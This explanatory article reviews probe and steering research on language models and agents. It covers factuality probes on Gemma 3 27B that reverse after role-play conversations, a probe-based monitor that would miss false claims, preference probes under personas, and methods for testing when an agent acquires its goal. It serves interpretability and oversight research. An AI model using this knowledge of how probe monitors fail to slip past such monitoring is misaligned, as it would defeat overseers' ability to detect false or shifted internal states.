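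The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and with yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They showed the model each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No" as if it had given that answer, and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression probe on these activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. The true answer was "Yes" for about half the questions, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word. Supplying both answers also let the researchers see how the model represents answers it would never give.

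For a question q and an answer a, the probe's logit is φ(q, a). A higher value means that the answer lies further towards the true side. The *margin score* adds up the differences between the true answer a⁺ and the false answer a⁻:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

This example uses invented logits for two questions, before and after a conversation in which the model claims to be conscious. The second question asks whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences), and Lampinen and colleagues count "No" as the true answer.

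| Question | Moment | "No" (counted as true) | "Yes" (counted as false) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sound travel through a vacuum? | before | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Do you experience qualia? | before | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Does sound travel through a vacuum? | after | 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Do you experience qualia? | after | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The margin falls from 7.5 before the conversation to 1.5 after it. It stays positive even though the answers about qualia have switched order, because the other question outweighs them. The researchers therefore calculate separate margins for *generic* questions, which the conversation shouldn't affect, and for questions about its topic. In the example, these are 4.5 and −3 after the conversation.

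A shift that the two answers share doesn't affect the margin. If both logits for a question fell by 4, the probe might classify both answers as false, but the margin would stay the same. In the conversation about consciousness, all the answers moved somewhat towards the false side. The researchers plotted the true and false answers separately and found that the false answers now also scored higher than the true ones.

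### Opposite day

The first experiment used a direction that Lampinen and colleagues had fitted with only the question in context. They put a short exchange before the test questions. In it, the user says it's opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model is shown giving two false answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun.

In the empty context, the direction separated true and false answers cleanly. The separation was much weaker after the announcement and had reversed after the two examples, so that false answers lay further towards the "true" side than true ones. A direction for ethics, fitted on yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. The model's behaviour changed in the same way, with its accuracy on general factual questions falling from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent.

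The researchers suspected that the direction had never represented truth alone. In an empty context, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, so a probe can't distinguish them and may have learned to detect the expected answer. The maze network's training had the same ambiguity, because the cheese and the corner coincided.

For their other main experiments, they therefore fitted the direction on questions from both contexts, with the labels still based on the facts. A probe for the expected answer would misclassify the opposite-day examples, so the regression had to find a direction that separates true from false whichever answer the model is supposed to give.

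### Conversations that change only the relevant answers

The team tested the improved direction on two conversations. One was part of a published dialogue about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed them as though it had.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the conversation's topic, it became negative, so the direction now placed the false answers on the true side, even though it had been fitted on opposite-day examples. The results were similar from about layer 25, where factuality first became reliably decodable, through the later layers.

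The model's answers changed too:

| Questions | Accuracy in an empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The generic questions are an important control. If the conversation had made the model encode truth along a different direction altogether, the old direction should have failed on them too. It still worked, so the change must be specific to how the model treats the topic. But the table does not rule out the earlier suspicion that the direction partly represents the answer that fits the context, since it reversed where the model's own answers did. The opposite-day examples would have trained the probe to ignore one reason for giving false answers, but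 a conversation can introduce others.

In either case, a monitor that used the probe to stop a conversation whenever the model represented its own statement as false would have missed the claims about chakras. An unsupervised method, which looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions without using labels, did no better. It often scored below chance after a conversation, sometimes even on the generic questions.

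### Arguments, stories and smaller models

The researchers got a similar result when they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal doesn't depend on replaying someone else's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations began to swing back and forth with the speaker after a few turns.

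The team could also partly undo the change by ending the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for questions about chakras moved a good way back towards the correct answers, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions got worse, although the model answered them about as accurately as before.

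Transcripts in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one had much less effect than the conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the representations of questions on that subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model being tested, had a somewhat larger effect, but still far less than the conversations did. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the transcript shows the model itself making the claims.

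The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version changed little. The larger models' representations may change more because these models are better at adapting to their context. Lampinen and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of size from the small model's weaker ability to use long contexts. They reproduced the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, but couldn't use that model for the conversations because it answered the consciousness questions at chance even in an empty context.

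### Steering that reverses

A direction whose meaning changes may also be unreliable for steering. To test this, the team fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the answer should be "Yes" or "No". In an empty context, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, adding it had about the same effect as in an empty context.

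So an experimenter can't assume a steering vector that works early will still work later, or that success in one long context will carry over to another. In the maze network, vectors from the first step did work at later steps, but that network had no memory of the steps in between.

The steering experiment doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction from the main experiments, because that direction came from a different token and different labels. The team read that direction after the answer, so they had no straightforward way to test whether it influences what the model says. They acknowledge that asking the question may shift the model's representations, and that they haven't found the mechanism behind the changes.

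The study also covers only a few conversations, because each needed its own set of questions, and the team chose dramatic conversations. Its directions concern factuality and ethics, so it did not test whether a direction for an agent's objective would reverse in the same way. But it shows that a probe can pass demanding tests at the start of a transcript, including one designed to separate truth from expected behaviour, and still give reversed readings later in the same transcript.

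### Playing a role or updating a belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-playing explanation, in which the model represents statements according to the character the transcript gives it, and its underlying knowledge may not have changed. The argument between two copies of the model supports this most directly, because the representations followed whichever side was speaking. The weak effect of stories also fits, since an author can describe a conscious machine without claiming to be one.

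Bigelow and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation in *Belief dynamics reveal the dual nature of in-context learning and activation steering*. As Lampinen and colleagues describe it, such changes are updates to the model's "beliefs" about the hidden concepts that may underlie its context. These beliefs resemble the belief states of agents that infer their task, and each turn of the conversation serves as evidence.

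Belief updating can produce a sudden reversal even when every turn provides equally strong evidence. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that it is in a conversation where the assistant is conscious, and each turn is five times as likely in such a conversation as in an ordinary one. The odds are 25 to 99 after two turns and 125 to 99 after three, so the more probable interpretation changes at the third turn.

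The argument between two copies is harder to explain if the belief is about a fixed fact, such as whether the model is conscious, because evidence about a fixed fact accumulates and shouldn't reverse every time the speaker changes. A belief about who is speaking now could change with each turn. In that case the two interpretations are nearly the same, since the model would be inferring which role to play and representing statements accordingly. The evidence seems to favour an explanation of this kind over a lasting change in what the model takes to be true.

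The distinction may matter less for an agent's objective than for factuality. An agent that adopts a character's objective will act on it while the role lasts, whether or not it has another objective underneath. But a probe should then find the current role's objective, which a few turns of conversation may be enough to replace.

### A probe that should change its answer

The facts about sound don't depend on the conversation, so a factuality probe that reverses has gone wrong. Preferences can depend on context, so a good preference probe should change with them. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report from the MATS training programme, tests whether a probe does this on Gemma 3 27B.

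The researcher repeatedly gave the model two tasks and let it choose which to do. The researcher used these choices to score each task, much as Brown and Young scored objects in mazes, but with the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic function. A task that scores 1 point higher than another would be chosen about 84 per cent of the time. The researcher then trained a linear probe to predict the scores of 10,000 tasks from the activations at the start of the model's reply. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

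The correlation was still 0.82 on topics left out of the probe's training, compared with 0.35 for a baseline that used a separate model's summary of the task text. This suggests that the probe does more than recognise topics the model likes, such as maths. As a stronger test, the researcher tried to change the model's preferences with system prompts that described a love or hatred of something, such as cheese, and compared the change in the model's choices with the change in the probe's output. The correlation between these changes was 0.95 for tasks on the subject of the prompt. It was 0.88 when the prompt expressed opposing preferences, such as loving cheese and hating maths, and the task involved both, such as a maths problem about cheese.

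The probe's output also correlated with the model's preferences under some personas. The researcher gave the model a persona, measured its choices again and fitted new scores. The probe, trained without any persona, had a correlation of 0.74 with the scores of a practical Midwesterner and 0.73 with those of an aesthete who finds mathematics repulsive. The correlation was 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, whose favourite tasks by far were the harmful requests that the model normally avoids.

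These results mostly qualify the reversal result. A direction that represents what the current character would claim or choose could account for both studies. It looks unreliable when the labels stay fixed, as with factuality, and reliable when researchers remeasure preferences for each character. Its meaning would be stable but relative to the role, so a change in the probe's output could correctly reflect a change in the model.

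The sadist persona comes closer to supporting the reversal result, because the probe stopped working where the preferences had changed most. The sadist's preferences were still linearly readable, since a probe trained on the villain predicted them with a correlation of 0.68. Training on three personas instead of one, with the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.67. Adding the opposite-day context to the factuality probe's training did not similarly help it on the conversations, perhaps because this was a single context, and quite unlike the conversations.

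The evidence that the model uses the preference direction is also modest. In pairs of tasks where the model initially had no firm preference, adding the direction at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's shifted the model's choices by about 17 per cent. Random directions had almost no effect.

The system prompts were in place before the model saw any task, so the study compares different episode starts. An experiment closer to the conversations of Lampinen and colleagues would let the model's preferences change within a single transcript, through what it says and does, and test whether the probe still tracked them.

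## A test that compares the two moments

When a probe trained on activations from the start of an episode fails later, the network may have lost the information or may encode it differently. Training a second probe on the later activations can help distinguish these cases.

Suppose an agent with memory starts in the centre of a square room, with a ball of a different colour at the middle of each wall. The first ball it touches gives a reward. The experimenter then returns the agent to the centre and swaps the balls, and the agent goes to the colour it touched before. As with the agent that followed the red ball, the experimenter can't tell from this behaviour when the agent got its goal.

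The experimenter records the network's activations twice in each episode, once at the start and once after the reward, when the agent is back in the centre and has seen the rearranged balls but hasn't moved. The label for both recordings is the colour the agent goes to after the swap. The experimenter selects episodes so that each colour is the label in a quarter of them, which makes chance accuracy 25 per cent.

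The experimenter trains one probe to predict the colour from the start activations and another to predict it from the later ones, then tests both probes at both moments, which gives four scores. The two scores from testing a probe at the moment it wasn't trained on measure *cross-time transfer*. All the test episodes must be new to both probes, because a probe trained on the start of an episode might score well later in that episode by using features specific to it.

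Each ball in this room lies in a different direction, so researchers can use the agent's first move to check the start probe independently. Once the method passes that check, they can use it in environments where first moves are less informative.

### Temporal generalization

The method comes from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014) call it *temporal generalization* in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*. Sensors record a person's brain activity many times a second while the person sees or hears one of several stimuli. For each time t, researchers train a classifier to identify the stimulus from the activity at t, then test it at every other time t′. The scores form a grid, with a row for each training time and a column for each test time.

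In one of their experiments, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different. Between about 100 and 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, classifiers could tell the two cases apart, but each one worked only around the time it was trained on. High scores appeared only along the grid's diagonal, which indicates that the brain went through a series of different patterns. For a later response to rare melodies, classifiers trained at one time also worked at many others, so the high scores filled a square, as we would expect from a stable pattern.

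If King and Dehaene had tested each classifier only at the time point it was trained on, they could not have distinguished a stable pattern from a series of changing ones. In some studies they review, classifiers also scored below chance at other time points, a result similar to the reversed directions in language models.

*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* applied the method to a question similar to the one about goals. People saw a cue that told them which task to do, followed by an object. Brain activity that identifies the task could reflect a remembered image of the cue, an abstract rule, or the choice the person is about to make. Similarly, when a prompt names the goal, a probe on a language model could be detecting the wording of the prompt rather than the goal itself.

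### Four possible results

The figures in the next four tables are invented for illustration. If the agent has its goal from the start and encodes it the same way throughout, all four scores are high:

| Same code at both moments (illustrative) | Tested at the start | Tested after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained at the start | 82% | 79% |
| Probe trained after feedback | 78% | 84% |

If the agent picks a ball at random and gets its goal from the reward, nothing at the start predicts the colour. Only the later probe works, and only on later activations:

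| Goal formed during the episode (illustrative) | Tested at the start | Tested after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained at the start | 26% | 24% |
| Probe trained after feedback | 27% | 85% |

An agent might also have its goal throughout but encode it differently after feedback. Each probe then works only at its own moment:

| Goal present but encoded differently (illustrative) | Tested at the start | Tested after feedback |
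|---|---|---|
| Probe trained at the start | 81% | 29% |
| Probe trained after feedback | 27% | 84% |

*The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* interprets this pattern in brain recordings as a sign that different populations of neurons are active at the two times. In an artificial agent, two other explanations need checking first.

One is a shift that affects every episode equally. Suppose one activation is 1 for red and −1 for blue at the start, but 6 for red and 4 for blue after feedback. A probe that outputs "red" whenever the activation is above zero will label every later episode red, although the difference between the colours hasn't changed. Subtracting the average at each moment (0 at the start and 5 later) fixes this. King and Dehaene recommend the AUC over accuracy for two-way problems because the AUC isn't sensitive to such shifts.

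The other is a habit unrelated to colour. Suppose the agent always goes up first. The colour of the top ball then predicts which ball it will touch and later pursue, so the start probe can succeed from the picture alone. After the swap, a different ball is at the top and the start probe fails. The later probe reads the remembered reward, which didn't exist at the start. This agent would produce the third table even though it acquired its goal during the episode.

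For the last case, let the agent be a language model whose prompt names a colour. A probe that only reads the prompt would give the same four scores as a stable goal, because the text is there at both moments. A third column, with the text removed, shows the difference:

| Probe only reads the prompt (illustrative) | Tested at the start | Tested after feedback | Tested after feedback, text removed |
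|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained at the start | 83% | 80% | 26% |
| Probe trained after feedback | 81% | 84% | 28% |

The third column is informative only alongside the agent's behaviour. If the agent still goes to the right ball without the text, it must have the goal in some form that the probes don't detect. If it doesn't, it may have been keeping the goal by rereading the text.

### Which differences would count

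With 200 test episodes, a probe that guesses gets 50 right on average. The standard error of its accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.25 × 0.75 / 200 ) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

A probe that guesses at random will score between 19 and 31 per cent about 95 per cent of the time (25 per cent plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). The scores of 24 to 29 per cent in the tables are therefore consistent with chance, while a score of 35 wouldn't be. A score well below 19 would suggest that the probe is systematically wrong, perhaps because the code has reversed.

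High scores are uncertain too. Ma and Rui report a 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard uncertainty range for a proportion, with every probe accuracy. For an accuracy of 80 per cent over 200 episodes, the interval is about 74 to 85 per cent. The gap between 82 and 79 in the first table could therefore easily be chance, but the gap between 81 and 29 in the third is far too large to be.

Intermediate differences are easier to judge because the probes share the same test episodes. Suppose the later probe scores 82 per cent and the start probe 75 per cent on later activations. If the scores came from separate sets of 200 episodes, a gap of up to 8 points could easily be chance. But suppose both probes are tested on the same 200 episodes, and only the later probe is right in 20 of them and only the start probe in 6. If the probes were equally good, each would be the only correct one in about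 half of these 26 episodes. The difference of 14 is 14/√26 ≈ 2.7 standard errors, which is good evidence that the later probe is better.

Even a reliable difference between the two transfer scores may be unrelated to the goal. King and Dehaene point out that a classifier trained on clean signals and tested on noisy ones tends to do better than one trained on noisy signals and tested on clean ones. If feedback strengthens the agent's representation, the later probe may therefore transfer to the start better than the start probe transfers to the later moment.

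If a researcher tests 30 layers with independent scores and reports the best score, it will exceed 31 per cent about half the time by chance alone. The researcher should therefore choose the layer on different episodes from those used to report its score.

### What each control rules out

To rule out a probe that reads the arrangement of the balls, researchers can train agents to pursue different colours and show them all the same first picture. Any difference between their activations must then come from their weights. Researchers should train several agents for each colour and leave some out of the probe's training, because with only one agent per colour the probe could learn to recognise individual networks. Fine-tuning all the agents from one network would make them more likely to store the goal in the same place. Episodes from the same agent are not independent tests, so 200 episodes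 from eight agents give an effective sample size smaller than 200.

No study discussed here has run this control, but Brown and Young trained agents that would suit it, using targets of different colours and shapes. They found that agents trained on more kinds of feature pursue more goals, so agents with a single training stage would probably be the easiest to compare.

The control in the last of the four tables removes the goal text. It has to remove the agent's own statements of the goal too, since a model that has written "I should go to the red ball" can reread that sentence. A weaker control changes the wording instead. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that probes trained on implicit cues about time also worked on explicit cues with a different vocabulary. This makes it less likely that a probe depends on particular words, though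 it could still depend on the prompt's meaning.

A third control clears the agent's memory after the reward, just before the experimenter swaps the balls. If the agent still goes to the same colour, the goal must come from its weights or from what it can currently see. If it chooses afresh, the goal depended on memory, but the agent may have stored it either at the first step or after the reward. To separate these, the experimenter can restore the memory saved at the episode start instead of clearing it. (The memory resets of Alver and Precup served a different purpose, since they were part of an agent's training.)

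Agents partly choose their own experience, so one that already prefers red will usually be rewarded for touching red. To break this link, the experimenter can replay another agent's history, feeding the network the observations, actions and rewards of an episode in which that agent touched, say, the blue ball. If the network then goes to red, its goal did not come from the reward. If it goes to blue, the history was enough to give it that goal, though it may have had a different one before. The replay also identifies an agent that always goes up first, because the start probe can no longer predict which ball will give the reward.

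An ideal agent's belief state doesn't depend on who chose the actions, because the action probabilities cancel out when it is calculated. Real networks may respond oddly to actions they would never take, but in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, replayed conversations had much the same effect as those the model generated itself.

### Random labels

The last control tests the probes themselves, using random labels like those in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In the paper's main example, a probe must identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. In the *control task*, each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears.

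| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network.

In the room with four balls, arrangements can take the place of words. Four balls can be arranged in four places in 24 ways. The experimenter gives each arrangement a random colour as its label and trains the probe on those labels. A high score means that the probe can succeed by recognising arrangements. The same arrangements must appear in training and testing. If each episode had its own random label instead, any probe would score at chance on new episodes, and the check would detect little more than leaks between the training and test data.

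If the later recordings come from different steps, the probe could also rely on the step number, for example because agents find the red ball sooner. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes that predict success from different positions in a model's reasoning. One control gives every position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the success rate there but not which questions succeed. The real probes outperformed the shuffled control by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

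*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a network with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the network's activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

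Arrangements may be easier to recognise at one moment than at the other, so the experimenter should run the control task separately at each. Hewitt and Liang found a similar difference between two layers of a language model. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but the second gave better selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

### Adding the vector at both moments

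Even if all four scores are high, the agent may not use what the probes read. To test this, the experimenter can build a steering vector from the start activations:

v = average activations before going to red − average activations before going to blue

The experimenter adds v at the start of some episodes and after feedback in others, and measures how much more likely the agent becomes to choose red over blue. The experimenter should measure only the agent's next choice, because a vector added at the start could change which ball the agent touches, and the reward could then give the agent a new goal that affects later choices. The experimenter then runs the same two tests with a second vector, built from the activations after feedback.

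Comparing percentages can be misleading here. Suppose that v adds 2 to the log odds of red over blue at both moments. At the start, an undecided agent's chance of choosing red rises from 50 to 88 per cent. After a reward for blue, an agent with a 2 per cent chance of choosing red rises only to 13 per cent. The gain shrinks from 38 percentage points to 11, although v has the same effect on the log odds.

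Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide evidence that log odds are the right scale. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona's answers while adding a steering vector at various strengths. A simple formula predicted the probability of answers that fit the persona:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

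Here m is the strength of the vector, N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial tendency, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. The vector's contribution, a·m, doesn't depend on how many examples the model has seen. For strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula fails for very strong vectors, and the reversed steering that Lampinen and colleagues found would require the constant a to change sign.

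For the agent in the room, the result might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Change in log odds of red over blue (illustrative) | Added at the start | Added after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the start | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Vector from after feedback | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| 20 random vectors of equal length | −0.4 to +0.4 | −0.4 to +0.4 |

This would support the third outcome, in which the agent has its goal throughout but encodes it differently at the two moments. If the vector from the start scored +2.1 and +1.9, the agent would appear to encode its goal the same way at both moments. If the vector did no better than the random vectors at either moment, then either the start probe is detecting something the agent doesn't use, or the vector is a poor one.

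The experimenter should use many random vectors, because their effects varied widely in the Sokoban experiments. The experimenter should also try several strengths, since activations may be larger later in an episode, making the same vector a relatively smaller change. Vectors from different moments may also differ in quality. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors computed after several examples had a weaker effect than those computed from a single question, even at equal length, and they could not explain why.

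### When a probe finds nothing

The agent could already have a goal even if the start probe scores 26 per cent, because a linear probe can miss a goal that is there. Suppose a network has two activations, each either 1 or −1, and the goal is red when they have the same sign and blue when they differ. If the four combinations are equally common, a logistic probe will end up with zero weights and give both colours 50 per cent every time, even though multiplying the two activations would identify the goal perfectly.

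Real networks encode some things in ways that linear probes miss. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) used probes to estimate how far diffusion language models had got in generating a text. Linear probes worked well in the early and middle layers, but by the final layers they did no better than guessing the average. Non-linear probes kept working deeper into the network and got worse only towards the end. A small non-linear probe is therefore worth trying before concluding that a goal is absent, along with a control task to check how much the probe can memorise.

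The researcher may also be looking in the wrong place. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, probe accuracy for an agent's subgoal rose from 30 to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the network. Fang and Rajan found that their transformer stores intermediate results at the tokens for past experiences and retrieves them when it makes a decision, so a probe on the current token alone could miss them. Or the researcher may be looking for the wrong quantity, as when Bush and colleagues tried to decode the Sokoban agent's future actions instead of its routes.

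A weak signal is also easy to miss. If a probe's true accuracy is 30 per cent, its measured accuracy over 200 episodes will fall within the range expected from chance about two-thirds of the time.

Failed steering is similarly ambiguous. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. They suggest that these models may encode the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that the method produced poor vectors. When steering did work, it usually worked in only one or a few layers, and these may not be the layers where a probe does best.

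A null result means more if the same method can find a goal that is known to be there. The experimenter could add a cue to the right colour in the first input of some episodes, then check that the start probe detects that colour using the same layers and number of episodes. If the probe succeeds with the cue but finds nothing without it, the agent is unlikely to have a goal of similar strength and form at the start.

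### Existing experiments that come close

A limited search of preprints found no study that makes this comparison in an agent that adapts while its weights stay fixed, though the search may have missed one.

The nearest precedent is *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021). Miconi evolved networks of 70 neurons that learn a new task over 400 trials by changing some of their own connections. In the test task, the network receives two signals, one after the other, and has to report whether they are the same. Miconi trained decoders for the correct answer at each instant of a trial and tested them at every other instant, first for trial 1 and then for trial 400. The network already encoded the answer in trial 1, and by trial 400 the encoding stayed stable for longer around the time of the response.

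Miconi made a separate decoding grid for each trial, so no decoder trained on the first trial was tested on the last. The decoders also read out a response rather than a goal, and the learning changes the connections between neurons. In language-model agents, *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a separate linear probe at each step of a task, but these probes predict success or failure. Lampinen and colleagues tested a probe from early in a conversation at a later point, but that probe was for factuality.

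A good first subject would be one of Wang and colleagues' recurrent agents, with four levers, only one of which gives a reward. The experimenter would choose that lever at random and leave any hint of it out of the first input, so the right answer would be known in advance, as in the ten-cell example. The scores should match the second table, and any other pattern would suggest a fault in the experiment.
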